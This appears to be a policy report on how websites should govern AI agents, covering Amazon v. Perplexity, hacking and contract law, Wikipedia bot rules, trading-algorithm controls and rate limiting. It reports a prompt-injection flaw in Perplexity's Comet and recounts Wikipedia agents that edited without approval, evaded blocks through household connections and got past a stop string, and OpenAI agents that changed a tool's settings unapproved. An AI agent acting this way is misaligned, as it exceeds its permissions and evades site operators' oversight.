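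Security gives platforms a stronger argument. In August 2025 the browser maker Brave disclosed a flaw in Comet, Perplexity's browser, that let attackers use prompt injection to reach data in a user's other open tabs. Search Engine Journal reports that Amazon cited Comet's weaknesses in its lawsuit. A shop that stores its customers' addresses and payment details can't inspect or repair another company's agent. Amazon also objected that Meta's agent, Muse, appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta said in its launch announcement that Muse can use what people put in its secure storage without seeing it.

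The ticket site will also have to handle complaints. If an agent buys the wrong seats, Ana will probably contact the site first, whoever the law eventually makes responsible. If 2% of 10,000 agent purchases end in a dispute and each takes fifteen minutes to handle, the site's staff will spend 50 hours on mistakes that another company's software made.

Extra traffic adds to these costs. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one query can generate twenty times as much traffic as a person. That figure comes from companies with an interest in the dispute, but the researchers accept server load as a legitimate reason for restrictions.

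Agents also cost platforms advertising income. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* reports that Perplexity accused Amazon of blocking Comet because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertisements. Perplexity meant this as a criticism, but the loss is real. If a ticket site earns 40 cents in advertising on each visit and half of its 10,000 daily visitors switch to agents, it loses €2,000 a day. It may raise fees to recover the money, and people who browse for themselves would pay those too.

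Pattison and colleagues doubt that lost advertising income justifies a ban, since people may already block advertisements in their browsers. They suggest that agents could pay small amounts for content instead. But they also say their principles would permit restrictions if agents destroyed publishers' income before new ways of paying for content developed. These positions seem consistent only if the case for restrictions depends on how much a site relies on advertising. A retailer still earns money when an agent buys something, while a news site may earn nothing when an agent reads an article.

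Some places are worth keeping for people even if agents cost nothing to serve. A support group for bereaved parents would lose something if its members couldn't tell whether a person had written a reply, even if an agent posted politely and only once a week. Pattison and colleagues accept this as a reason to keep agents out, but only as an exception that needs concrete justification. That requirement seems too demanding for a group whose members joined to talk to other people.

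### Is an agent just another browser?

Much of the case for access depends on treating an agent as a tool like a browser. The argument is that a website shouldn't treat customers differently for using an agent, just as it shouldn't treat them differently for using Chrome or Safari. Perplexity told the appeals court that Comet's agent resembles Safari filling in a customer's address and card number at the checkout. Amazon replied that a browser passively displays pages, while this agent works out where to go with instructions from Perplexity's servers. At the hearing in June 2026, one of the judges, Eric Tung, suggested a different analogy, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity enters Amazon's computers with it. He added that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy", according to Stockopedia, an investment site that carried a report of the hearing.

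Ana has the same account and the same right to buy two tickets whether she uses a browser or an agent, so the browser analogy holds for what she is entitled to do. But agents behave differently from browsers. Safari opens a page when Ana clicks on a link, while an agent may open fifty because of one sentence she typed. An agent may also obey malicious text that Safari would only display. A site that limits agents' requests or asks for confirmation is responding to those differences. The analogy is therefore a good argument against bans, but it doesn't show that every separate rule for agents is wrong.

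Pattison and colleagues also have to explain why platforms may stop Ana from sharing her account with a friend but not with an agent. They answer that a friend gets something he would otherwise have to pay for, while an agent gains nothing for itself and would never have been a customer.

This is true of the software but leaves out the company that runs it. Perplexity receives the screenshots that Comet's agent takes. In November 2026, Comet users filed a proposed class action alleging that the browser collected their browsing histories even after they had opted out (Kim, 2026, *Perplexity AI Misled Comet Users On Privacy, Suit Says*). The allegation is unproven, but it shows what an operator could gain from the tasks users give its agent. An operator that keeps no data still earns subscription fees. It also recommends products in place of the shops, which can charge advertisers for recommendations.

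Whether the operator reuses the content also matters. A newspaper probably loses no sale when Ana's agent reads an article through her subscription and summarises it for her, but it may lose many if the operator keeps the article and uses it to answer a thousand other people. Platforms could reasonably require, as a condition of access, that operators gain nothing from a visit beyond their fee. Pattison and colleagues' rule against exceeding the user's authority already partly requires this.

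### What American hacking law forbids

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law from the 1980s, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or by going beyond the access one has. A company that loses at least $5,000 in a year because of such a crime can also sue.

Courts have narrowed the law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access only if they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not if they use permitted access for a bad purpose. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* describes the test as whether a gate is up or down. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that the law probably doesn't cover collecting pages that anyone can open without logging in.

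Neither case settles what an agent may do inside Ana's password-protected account. *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) comes closer. Power Ventures used Facebook members' accounts, with their consent, to send promotional messages to their friends. The Ninth Circuit held that the company broke the CFAA by continuing after Facebook had told it in writing to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that a platform could therefore withdraw a company's access even when users had willingly shared their credentials.

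Amazon followed the same steps with Perplexity. Before Comet's release, it told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not enter its store, and it repeated this after the launch. Amazon's lawyers then sent the *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), dated October 31, which accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently. Amazon sued within days.

In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, the appeals court lifted the trial judge's temporary ban. Smith (2026), writing for the three judges, explained their conclusion that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing the shop. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, so the agent itself could not be the offender. The judges then asked whether Perplexity had used the agent to enter Amazon's computers. They relied on the *Brief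 of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with Mozilla and others. According to the brief, Perplexity's Comet browser requests pages from Amazon on the user's own computer, and Perplexity's servers communicate only with the agent, never with Amazon's servers.

*Power Ventures* did not prevent this conclusion, because the court in that case had assumed that the company accessed Facebook and mainly considered whether it was authorised. Smith gave two further reasons for caution. Since the CFAA is a criminal law, judges resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading could also have made its own customers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access. Civil-liberties groups had similarly warned in the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) that Amazon's interpretation would discourage journalism and research in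 the public interest.

Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the judges either. Amazon argued that the agent might miss the best price or delivery option, but the judges considered damage to the general shopping experience too abstract. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. This weakens Amazon's case for an emergency ban, but it doesn't show that agents are safe. A platform with a record of actual incidents would have a much better argument.

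The ruling may also not protect agents that run in a cloud browser, because it depends on Comet's requests coming from the customer's own computer. With a cloud browser, the operator's machines contact the shop. A court could still decide that the user is the real visitor, but it would need a different reason. Smith expressly left open what would happen if Perplexity controlled the agent in a way that took it into Amazon's servers.

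### Blocking, contracts and trespass

In ruling for Perplexity, the judges decided only that Amazon probably couldn't use hacking law against a company whose agent got past technical barriers. They did not require Amazon to let Comet in. Platforms have wide freedom to use such barriers, and Amazon blocked Muse less than seven weeks after the ruling.

Smith noted that the decision doesn't affect Amazon's ability to regulate access through its agreements with customers. Pattison and colleagues similarly read the *hiQ* litigation as affirming that a platform may forbid automated access in its terms even when the data are public. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), however, a court allowed a company to collect data from pages it visited without logging in.

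If the shop relies on contract law to enforce its rule, its easiest option may be to suspend Ana, because she accepted its terms when she opened her account and the company behind her agent may never have agreed to them. That would punish the person with the least control over how the agent identifies itself.

Trespass law gives platforms less help. eBay's case against Bidder's Edge and Intel's case over mass emails both concerned trespass to chattels, which covers interference with someone else's movable property, including servers. Since Intel lost in 2003, a platform in California has needed to show damage or impairment, and an agent that opens forty pages to buy two tickets causes neither. A platform might succeed against an operator whose many agents together overload the platform's servers, if it could prove those agents caused the damage.

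Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on September 10. On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from the company's own servers.

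At a hearing on November 20, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about what Perplexity's employees had done themselves, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The judge has since dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, December 1, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The device could matter a great deal because the August decision depended on the evidence then before the court about how Comet worked.

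### Proposals for a right of access

A general right for users' agents would probably need new legislation. Pattison and colleagues think the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, could already act against a platform that promises open access but secretly blocks agents, because hiding the block may deceive customers. But they doubt it could create a right of access by itself. Competition law might cover a redesign that does nothing except exclude rivals. They compare this to the accusation that Keurig changed its coffee machines to reject other companies' capsules. A platform that could point to a real security benefit would be much harder to challenge.

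On June 29, 2026, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of a bill closer to their proposals, the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, or AI AGENT Act. A discussion draft invites comments before a bill is formally introduced and has no legal force. Warner is also behind the ACCESS Act of 2025, which would make it easier for people to move their data between platforms and use competing services together.

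The European Union has created a right of this kind in banking. Its second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, lets customers use another company to view their accounts or start payments. That company must identify itself to the bank, and the bank may refuse it access only for objective, documented reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent use. These rules resemble the principles of delegation, transparency and proportional restriction, but they also require the outside company to be authorised by or registered with a regulator.

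The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest online platforms to give companies continuous access to a user's data when the user has authorised them. Privacy law, by contrast, puts pressure on sites to restrict the automated collection of personal data, as Pattison and colleagues note. A registered company could therefore help Ana's assistant check her bank balance before it shops, but neither the directive nor the Digital Markets Act gives the assistant a right to buy concert tickets for her.

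## How have Wikipedia and financial exchanges governed automated participants?

European banking law requires outside companies to register before they can use a customer's account. English Wikipedia and the stock exchanges set their own conditions for software long before AI shopping assistants existed. Volunteers have run bots on Wikipedia since 2002, and programs now send most of the orders on large stock exchanges. Wikipedia's editors and the exchanges have had time to find out which of their rules work.

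### How a bot gets permission to edit

Wikipedia's bot policy, as it stood in May 2024, gives three reasons for holding bots to a higher standard than people. They can edit far faster, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and a faulty one can cause severe disruption. Suppose an editor called Ruth wants a program to add the date to every "citation needed" tag, so that volunteers can find the oldest ones. She has to go through five steps:

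1. **Separate account:** Ruth opens an account whose name shows that it is automated, usually by ending in "Bot". The program may edit only while logged in to it.
2. **Named operator:** The bot's page prominently identifies Ruth's own account. She must answer questions about the bot and repair any damage it does.
3. **Request for approval:** She describes the task, how fast and how often the program will run, and the evidence that other editors want it done.
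4. **Trial:** The Bot Approvals Group, a set of volunteers with programming experience, usually allows a short supervised run. Ruth reviews the edits and fixes mistakes.
5. **Approval:** If the trial goes well, the group approves this one task. A completely new task usually needs another request.

The operator's name can be a pseudonym on Wikipedia. People can still contact Ruth through her account, and its record of past edits gives her a reputation to lose.

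By custom, a Wikipedia bot makes at most twenty edits a minute unless it has explicit approval to go faster. If a volunteer needs thirty seconds to check an edit, keeping up with one bot at full speed would take ten people. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, operators should therefore run most tasks slowly enough for others to review the edits when necessary. Removing vandalism is urgent, but tasks such as renaming categories can be done slowly. Operators can also set a bot to slow down automatically when Wikipedia's servers fall behind.

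An approved bot gets a "bot flag" on its account. The flag lifts some of the software's technical limits and hides the bot's edits by default from the list of recent changes that volunteers patrol. This is sensible, because checking the program once saves people from checking thousands of identical edits. But it also makes a bad approval more harmful, since fewer people will be watching the bot's edits.

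If a Wikipedia bot starts adding the wrong dates, other editors can try the stop button that many bots have on their pages, and then write to its operator. If the operator doesn't respond and the damage continues, editors can ask an administrator to block the bot. In an emergency, they can go straight to an administrator. Administrators may block an unapproved bot without any of these steps.

Two of the policy's less well-known rules are directly relevant to AI agents. The first is that unsupervised bots generally may not make changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling and grammar, because a program can't foresee every exception. An agent that writes a whole article by itself goes far beyond what this rule allows. The second is that a bot making edits for other people should preferably use the requesting person's own account. If it uses its own account instead, it must publicly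 name the person, verify their identity by a method that is hard to fake, and serve only people who know enough to direct it.

### How approved bots behaved

Testing bots one at a time doesn't show how they will affect each other. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) counted how often bots undid each other's edits in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. On English Wikipedia, a bot reverted other bots 105 times on average over the decade, while a person reverted other people about three times. Some of the difference is because bots make many more edits than people.

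The word "fight" may also be wrong. In *Operationalizing conflict and cooperation between automated software agents in Wikipedia* (2017), Geiger and Halfaker repeated and extended the analysis and concluded that most of these reversals were routine maintenance. For example, when editors rename an article, a bot updates the links that lead to it. If they later change the name back, another bot restores the old links, and a simple count includes this as a reversal even though neither bot made a mistake. Much of the activity involved links between language editions, and it dropped off after Wikipedia moved those links to a central database in 2013.

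The benefits of bots are easier to measure. ClueBot NG, which detects and removes vandalism, stopped working four times in the first half of 2011. In *When the Levee Breaks* (2013), Geiger and Halfaker used these outages as a natural experiment and found that bad edits took almost twice as long to be removed while the bot was down. People and other tools eventually removed most of what the bot would have caught. A ban on all automated editors would have left that vandalism visible to readers for longer.

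### The 2026 rule on machine-written text

On March 20, 2026, English Wikipedia's volunteers accepted a policy that prohibits using large language models, the technology behind chatbots and most AI agents, "to generate or rewrite article content", according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The earlier guideline had only barred generating new articles from scratch, according to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided a person reviews them and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate if they are fluent enough to check the result, according to Engadget's *Wikipedia has banned AI-generated articles*.

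The rule applies both to a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer and to an agent that edits alone, so it is not strictly an asymmetric constraint, although an agent can write very little without breaking it. Its weakness is that nobody can see who or what wrote a sentence. Volunteers look for invented references and telltale phrasing. Since September 24, 2026, the site's visual editor has also warned people who paste in text that carries hidden data from a major chatbot, but an agent that submits text through the API doesn't see the warning.

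A case earlier that month had shown why speed is a poor test. *TomWikiAssist*, a piece in the newsletter The Wikipedian, describes an agent of that name that began writing articles about AI safety and forecasting in the first week of March. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the style and flagged it on March 6. The agent then admitted that it was an AI agent and added a notice to its user page. One editor got the underlying model to stop responding by posting a string of characters designed for that purpose, and another editor blocked the account.

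The editor who had blocked the agent later asked about its purpose. The agent answered at length and gave what it claimed was its operator's full name. Somebody tried the stop string again, but it failed, apparently because the operator had since changed the agent's code. The agent then posted a complaint about the editors' conduct and lost the right to edit even its own discussion page.

The agent conceded in a blog post, quoted by Gizmodo, that it had not asked for approval. It also wrote that its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia but that it chose the articles itself. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) identifies the operator as the chief technology officer of the company Covexent. But editors had first learned a name for the operator from the agent, which could have made it up. Wikipedia's bot policy avoids this problem by requiring the operator's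 account to request approval.

The agent's blog described its work as "editing at scale", but The Wikipedian reports that it worked at a human pace and volume. That account fits better with the debate among editors, some of whom said that rules made for fast bots would miss an agent like this one. On March 19 editors reported a second suspected agent, which had ignored warnings and used household internet connections to reach the site. They blocked that one too. Both agents were fairly easy to catch, so these cases don't show how many careful agents went unnoticed.

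A more serious episode became public in October. The Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) describes edits that the foundation believes were made by agents run by OpenAI. None of the agents had sought approval. Almost all the edits were tests on practice pages. English Wikipedia's policy allows a very small number of such tests without a request, so the lack of approval matters more for the few changes the agents made to a citation tool's settings. The foundation thinks the agents were trying to fetch data from other sites through the tool.

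The agents also crawled millions of pages, although the bot policy tells operators who need large amounts of text to download a ready-made copy. The foundation said that this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of a data service in May, but OpenAI told reporters that it had not verified this (Mint, *OpenAI bots made millions of Wikipedia requests, may have contributed to outage*). Months later, the foundation found it hard to work out whose agents these were and had to investigate at its own expense. If the agents had used labelled accounts with named operators, an administrator could have blocked them on the first day and written to someone at OpenAI.

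### Testing and stopping a trading algorithm in Europe

Exchanges start from a stronger position because nobody can send them an order anonymously. A trading firm's software places, changes and cancels orders by sending messages through a connection known to belong to that firm. Many of these messages never lead to a trade. For example, a market maker has to update its offers whenever the market moves, because it offers to buy and sell the same share throughout the day and earns the difference between the two prices.

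The European Union's second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) has applied since January 2018. Its rules on algorithmic trading cover programs, fast or slow, that decide details such as the timing, price or size of an order with little or no human involvement. Wikipedia's rules for bots, by contrast, had come to rely in practice on bots being fast and repetitive enough to notice.

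Before using a new algorithm, a firm must test it away from the live market and check that it works properly with the exchange's systems. The firm then releases it cautiously, with preset limits on things like the number of different securities it trades and the value of its orders. For example, a misplaced decimal might make a new program try to buy 10,000 shares at €20 instead of 100. If the firm had capped each order at €5,000, its own system would reject this €200,000 order.

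The firm must keep such checks running after the launch. They must block orders that are implausibly priced or too large, limit how many messages the firm sends, and switch a strategy off after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on. Staff monitor the trading in real time, and automatic alerts must reach them within five seconds of a problem.

The firm also needs a kill switch, which the rules call "kill functionality", that can immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders on every exchange it uses. To cancel only the faulty orders, it must know which algorithm produced each order and which trader, desk or client was responsible. Exchanges must be able to identify orders that came from an algorithm, the algorithm used and the person who initiated the order, which is a form of identity binding for every message.

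MiFID II also tells exchanges to limit how many messages a firm may send for each trade it completes. The formula adopted under the directive is

$$\text{order-to-trade ratio}=\frac{\text{number of order messages}}{\text{number of trades}}-1$$

New orders, changes and cancellations all count as order messages. A firm that sends 1,000 messages in one stock and completes 50 trades has a ratio of 19. The exchange calculates a similar ratio using the number of shares, so that a firm can't offset huge unfilled orders with many tiny trades. Each exchange sets its own maximum. Cancellations made with the kill switch don't count, because a firm in trouble might otherwise hesitate to use it for fear of exceeding the limit.

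### Making the broker responsible

Most traders are not members of an exchange and reach it through a broker. Before 2010, some American brokers let clients send orders directly to exchanges under the broker's name without checking the orders first, a practice traders called "naked access". The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010 to end it.

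Under the rule, the broker must set a credit or capital limit for each client in advance and reject any order that would take the client over it. Suppose a hedge fund has a limit of $10 million and has already used $9.8 million. If one of its programs sends an order for $500,000, the broker's system must stop the order before it reaches the exchange. The limit covers the client's total through that broker, no matter how many programs the client runs.

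The broker must also reject orders that appear to be duplicates or to have a mistaken price or size. Only people and accounts the broker has approved may use the connection. The controls generally have to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so it can't rely only on the client's own software. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls meet the rule's requirements.

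This arrangement puts the duty on a company that knows the client, sees the order before anyone else and can lose its licence. The exchange doesn't need to inspect every trader's program. European law puts a similar duty on firms that give their clients direct electronic access to a market.

### What went wrong at Knight Capital

The market access rule was already in force when Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. The SEC's October 2013 order against the firm describes the failure in detail.

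Knight was installing new software on the eight servers that split customers' large orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one server. The new code reused a setting that had once started Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When the market opened, orders carrying that setting triggered the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

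Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares to fill the customer's order. But in 2005, Knight moved the counter that triggered the stop and did not test Power Peg afterwards. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, Power Peg could buy them and then keep buying. From 212 customer orders, the system sent millions of smaller orders and made about four million trades.

Knight's employees did not know what was causing the trades. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg too. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them.

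Knight was a registered broker trading under its own name, so everyone could tell whose orders these were. It also had its own capital at risk, and it still lost roughly $10 million a minute. Identity binding made it easy to decide who would bear the loss but did not limit it. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where many of the unwanted shares were accumulating, but had not connected the limit to any control that could stop new orders.

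The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule. It found that the firm had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving its system with those that had come in. A few lines of software could have made that comparison. Europe later required firms to switch off a strategy after a set number of repetitions, which addresses much the same failure. A kill switch would have let staff stop trading without first understanding the cause.

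### What happens when messages cost money

Limits on messages have their own drawbacks. In April 2012 the regulator of Canada's stock markets began basing part of its fees on the number of messages a firm sent, including orders and cancellations. Malinova, Park and Riordan, in *Do Retail Traders Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (2013), compared trading on the Toronto Stock Exchange before and after the change, using data that let them follow individual traders.

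Message traffic from algorithms fell by 30%. The bid-ask spread, the gap between the best prices for buying and selling a share, rose by 9%. On a share with a ten-cent spread, buying and immediately selling 1,000 shares would have cost $100 before the fee took effect and $109 afterward. The researchers traced the change to the traders who sent the most messages, which makes the fee a plausible cause, although other events that spring may have contributed to the difference.

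The spread probably widened because many of those messages were useful to others. A market maker that pays for each update will change its prices less often and offer slightly worse ones to protect itself from trading at an outdated price. Friederich and Payne, in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* (2015), also found that trading conditions worsened after the Italian exchange began charging firms with high order-to-trade ratios.

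The Oslo exchange had better results with a more selective charge, introduced in September 2012. It applied only to firms that sent more than 70 orders for each trade, and orders that stayed available for at least a second did not count. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (*Throttling hyperactive robots*, 2018) found that the charge had little effect on spreads, the number of shares on offer or price swings. The contrast suggests that which orders a limit counts can matter as much as how strict it is.

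Charging Ana's agent for checking forty seat maps on a ticket site would not raise other buyers' prices in the way that Canada's fee widened the spread, because the agent offers nothing to those buyers. The charge could still weaken competition if it led agents to compare fewer sellers.

### What the open web lacks

Wikipedia and financial exchanges arrived at similar requirements for automated participants, but only the exchanges control who can enter. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and its volunteers control which accounts get the bot flag.

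| | English Wikipedia | Stock exchanges | A ticket site visited by Ana's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the software | An editor with a known account | A licensed firm or its broker | Ana's account, if the site can't identify the operator |
| Check before it starts | Public request and supervised trial | Testing, cautious release and approval of clients | Usually none |
| Main limit | About twenty edits a minute and only the approved task | Caps on order size, messages and each client's total | A limit on each account or connection |
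| Emergency stop | Stop button or block | Kill switch, or the broker cuts the connection | Block, after which the agent may return under a new account |
| Undoing mistakes | Any editor can restore the earlier version | The exchange cancels trades only in narrow cases | A refund, if the seller agrees |

An exchange controls who can connect, so it can enforce its rules against firms that would prefer to ignore them. A trading firm that loses its connection can't open a new account under another name the same day. Wikipedia has much less power over bots whose operators don't ask for approval, but for two decades it mostly didn't need it. People who wanted to make 100,000 small corrections needed the bot flag, and unapproved bots were easy to spot because they edited quickly. An agent that writes one article a day doesn't need the flag, so its operator gains little by declaring it and risks a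 refusal.

Other websites could make registration worthwhile by offering something agents need, such as a faster connection or seats held for longer. Reproducing the broker's role would be harder. The company that hosts Ana's assistant could do a similar job by capping her agents' total spending and refusing orders above €200, but no rule like 15c3-5 requires it to. If Ana runs an agent on her own laptop, there may be no company in the middle. Even in finance, brokers don't fully solve this problem, because a fund with a $10 million limit at each of two brokers can reach $20 million without either broker seeing the total.

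A broker can also check an order within a fraction of a second because every order has the same few parts, such as the share, the price and the quantity. Clicks on a web page have no such standard form, so the same click by Ana's agent might open a seat map, accept a contract or pay for two tickets, depending on the page. An operator would have to work out which before it could enforce her limit.

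## What should a rate limit on agents count?

A ticket site can count an agent's requests even if it doesn't know what each one will do, but it is harder to decide whose requests to add together. A limit of 120 requests an hour has very different effects if it applies to each customer, to each copy of a customer's agent, or to the company that runs agents for thousands of customers.

### The token bucket

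Many websites enforce rate limits with an algorithm called the token bucket. The site keeps an imaginary bucket for each visitor, which holds at most $b$ tokens and gains $r$ a second. Each request uses one token. When the bucket is empty, the site refuses further requests or makes them wait. These tokens are only a running count and are unrelated to the signed tokens that prove an agent's identity.

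A visitor with a full bucket can spend all $b$ tokens at once and then use each new token as it arrives. The most requests one visitor can make in $t$ seconds is therefore

$$N(t)=rt+b$$

If $r$ is 1 and $b$ is 20, a visitor can make 60 + 20 = 80 requests in the first minute. Over an hour the maximum is 3,620, barely more than one a second, so the size of the bucket matters mainly for short bursts. Ana's agent could open 20 seat maps immediately and another 20 over the next twenty seconds. A person clicking through ten of them would not reach the limit.

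A simpler method is to allow 80 requests in each clock minute and then reset the counter. But a visitor could send 80 requests just before the reset and 80 just after it, for a total of 160 in about two seconds, while the token bucket would allow 22 in that time.

A site can also deduct different numbers of tokens for different requests. It might deduct one for a cached page and ten for a search of its whole database. Crossref now does something similar by setting its limits by type of request.

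For some traffic, removing the need for requests is better than limiting them. Galilee, Papper and Galloni report in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that well-behaved bots on Cloudflare's network make billions of requests for pages that have not changed since their last visit. Cloudflare now tells OpenAI's crawler when a page has changed, so the crawler doesn't have to keep checking. OpenAI pays for this information, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*.

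### When a second identity pays

The formula gives the maximum for one identity. Someone who opens fifty accounts has fifty buckets and can make 4,000 requests in the first minute without exceeding the limit on any of them. This is called a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) analysed it for peer-to-peer systems, where strangers' computers share work without a central owner.

Douceur considered a computer that knows others only through their messages. Its only direct way to tell whether two identities belong to different parties is to set a task that one party could not do alone. He proved that someone with $\rho$ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can present $\rho$ identities. If a site makes its entry test easy enough for an old phone, a server with 1,000 times the phone's computing power can pass as 1,000 phones.

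Even that limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can use one computer to pass it under any number of names, one after another. A ticket site whose customers register throughout the year can't test them all at once.

Douceur concluded that unless a trusted central authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different party, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions. A ticket site controls its accounts, but that control doesn't show which of them belong to the same person. The site would have to rely on someone who knows, such as a bank or a government. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that the authority must give each party exactly one certificate, and that Douceur did not explain how to ensure this.

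Most sites don't need to make extra identities impossible, only unprofitable. Suppose another identity costs $c$ to create and lasts $T$ seconds before the site closes it, and each extra request brings a profit of $v$. Another identity pays when

$$v(rT+b)>c$$

With the same bucket as before, an identity that lasts an hour provides 3,620 extra requests. If each is worth a tenth of a cent, they bring in €3.62, so buying an identity is profitable at €1 but not at €5. At €1, the buyer breaks even after about 16 minutes. A site that closes false accounts within ten minutes would make them unprofitable at that price without raising the cost of registration for anyone.

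This calculation works for collecting prices but not for buying scarce tickets. If a reseller makes €50 on each ticket and the site allows two per account, a new account can bring in €100 from a single order, so slowing its requests would make almost no difference. The site would have to make each new account cost more than €100, which would drive away ordinary customers, or find out which accounts belong to the same person.

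Accounts also vary in how much money and effort they take to create. Lee argues in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* that attackers can switch network addresses effortlessly but find it much harder to keep creating credible accounts. However, disposable email services let them register thousands of accounts cheaply. One site owner told Cloudflare that more than half of the 1,000 new users in one month were fake identities that took a free trial and disappeared. Agents make signing up even easier. Cloudflare (2026) has let agents open accounts and start paid subscriptions for their users since April, though the fee for a paid subscription remains a deterrent.

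### What the site could count

A site can apply its limit to at least five different things, and each choice restricts some innocent visitors and misses some heavy ones.

| Unit | Who it wrongly restricts | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Everyone who shares the address, such as an office or the customers of one cloud agent | Anyone who can switch between many addresses |
| Account | Families and teams who share a login | Anyone who opens more accounts, and visitors who don't log in |
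| Agent instance | A user who gives one agent a lot of legitimate work | Anyone who starts another copy |
| Operator | The operator's other customers | Users who spread their work over several operators or run their own agents |
| Human user | People with a good reason for heavy use, and people who can't prove who they are | Anyone who pays others to lend their identities |

Network addresses are easy to count because every request has one, but an address doesn't always correspond to one person. A virtual private network (VPN) sends many customers' traffic through the same addresses, and Engadget reports that Google says this shared traffic can trigger CAPTCHAs. Cloud-based agents have the same problem, since thousands of users may reach a site through one operator's machines. An agent that uses household internet connections, as one suspected agent on Wikipedia did, can avoid a limit on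 addresses.

Because users can start more copies of an agent at almost no cost, a limit on each agent instance is useful mainly against accidents. If an agent gets stuck reloading a page, for example, the problem will usually stay within one instance.

A limit on each human user fits the ticket site's two-ticket allowance best. It would stop Ana from buying four tickets through two agents, but it would also stop a teacher from buying thirty for a school trip unless the site made an exception. The site would need proof that two accounts don't belong to the same person, which is much harder to get than a password.

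Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, a company that issues digital proof that someone is a real person, propose that sites ask for different levels of identification depending on the risk. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* describes four of them:

- **Nothing:** the user brings no identifier, and the site can judge only the agent.
- **Session:** the site can link the requests that one agent instance makes during a visit.
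- **Account:** a stable identifier from the operator or another company links a user's requests across visits.
- **Unique:** a lasting identifier, such as a government ID or a proof-of-human credential, is the same everywhere.

A ticket site could use these levels as units for its limits, counting seat map views by session, held seats by account, and purchases in a two-per-person sale by unique user. Sites should rarely require the strictest level, because an identifier that is the same everywhere lets companies connect a person's activity across sites. Tools for Humanity would also gain business if many sites required it.

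### Ezra and her four clients

Operators are particularly hard to limit because their customers can be hard to tell apart. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) discusses agents that act for millions of people while hiding those people from the sites the agents visit. It illustrates the problem with Ezra, a human personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. In Biometric Update's account of the example, a bank notices that one client is using Ezra to guess passwords. The bank deals only with Ezra, so it can stop the guessing only by banning her, and the other three clients lose her services too.

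A rate limit on Ezra would cause a milder version of the same problem. If she is limited to 120 requests an hour and one client's errands use 110, the other three clients have to share the remaining ten.

If an operator's 10,000 customers on one ticket site all share a bucket that refills by one request a second, each can make only about one request every three hours. The site could refill the bucket 10,000 times faster, but a single customer could then send 10,000 requests a second, thirty times what the site can handle.

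A site can avoid this if it can tell the operator's customers apart. Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection (Early Access)* describes one way to tell them apart, using a hashed user ID. Hashing turns a piece of text into a scrambled string, and the same text always produces the same string. When Ana's agent logs in to the ticket site with her username, Cloudflare hashes the username into an identifier unique to that site. Cloudflare says it doesn't store the username itself.

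The site's owner can then see how much activity comes from each identifier, even when thousands come through the same operator. If someone is using one identifier to guess passwords, a rule can log its requests, require an extra check or block it without affecting everyone else. In Ezra's case, the bank could block the one client's account and keep serving the other three.

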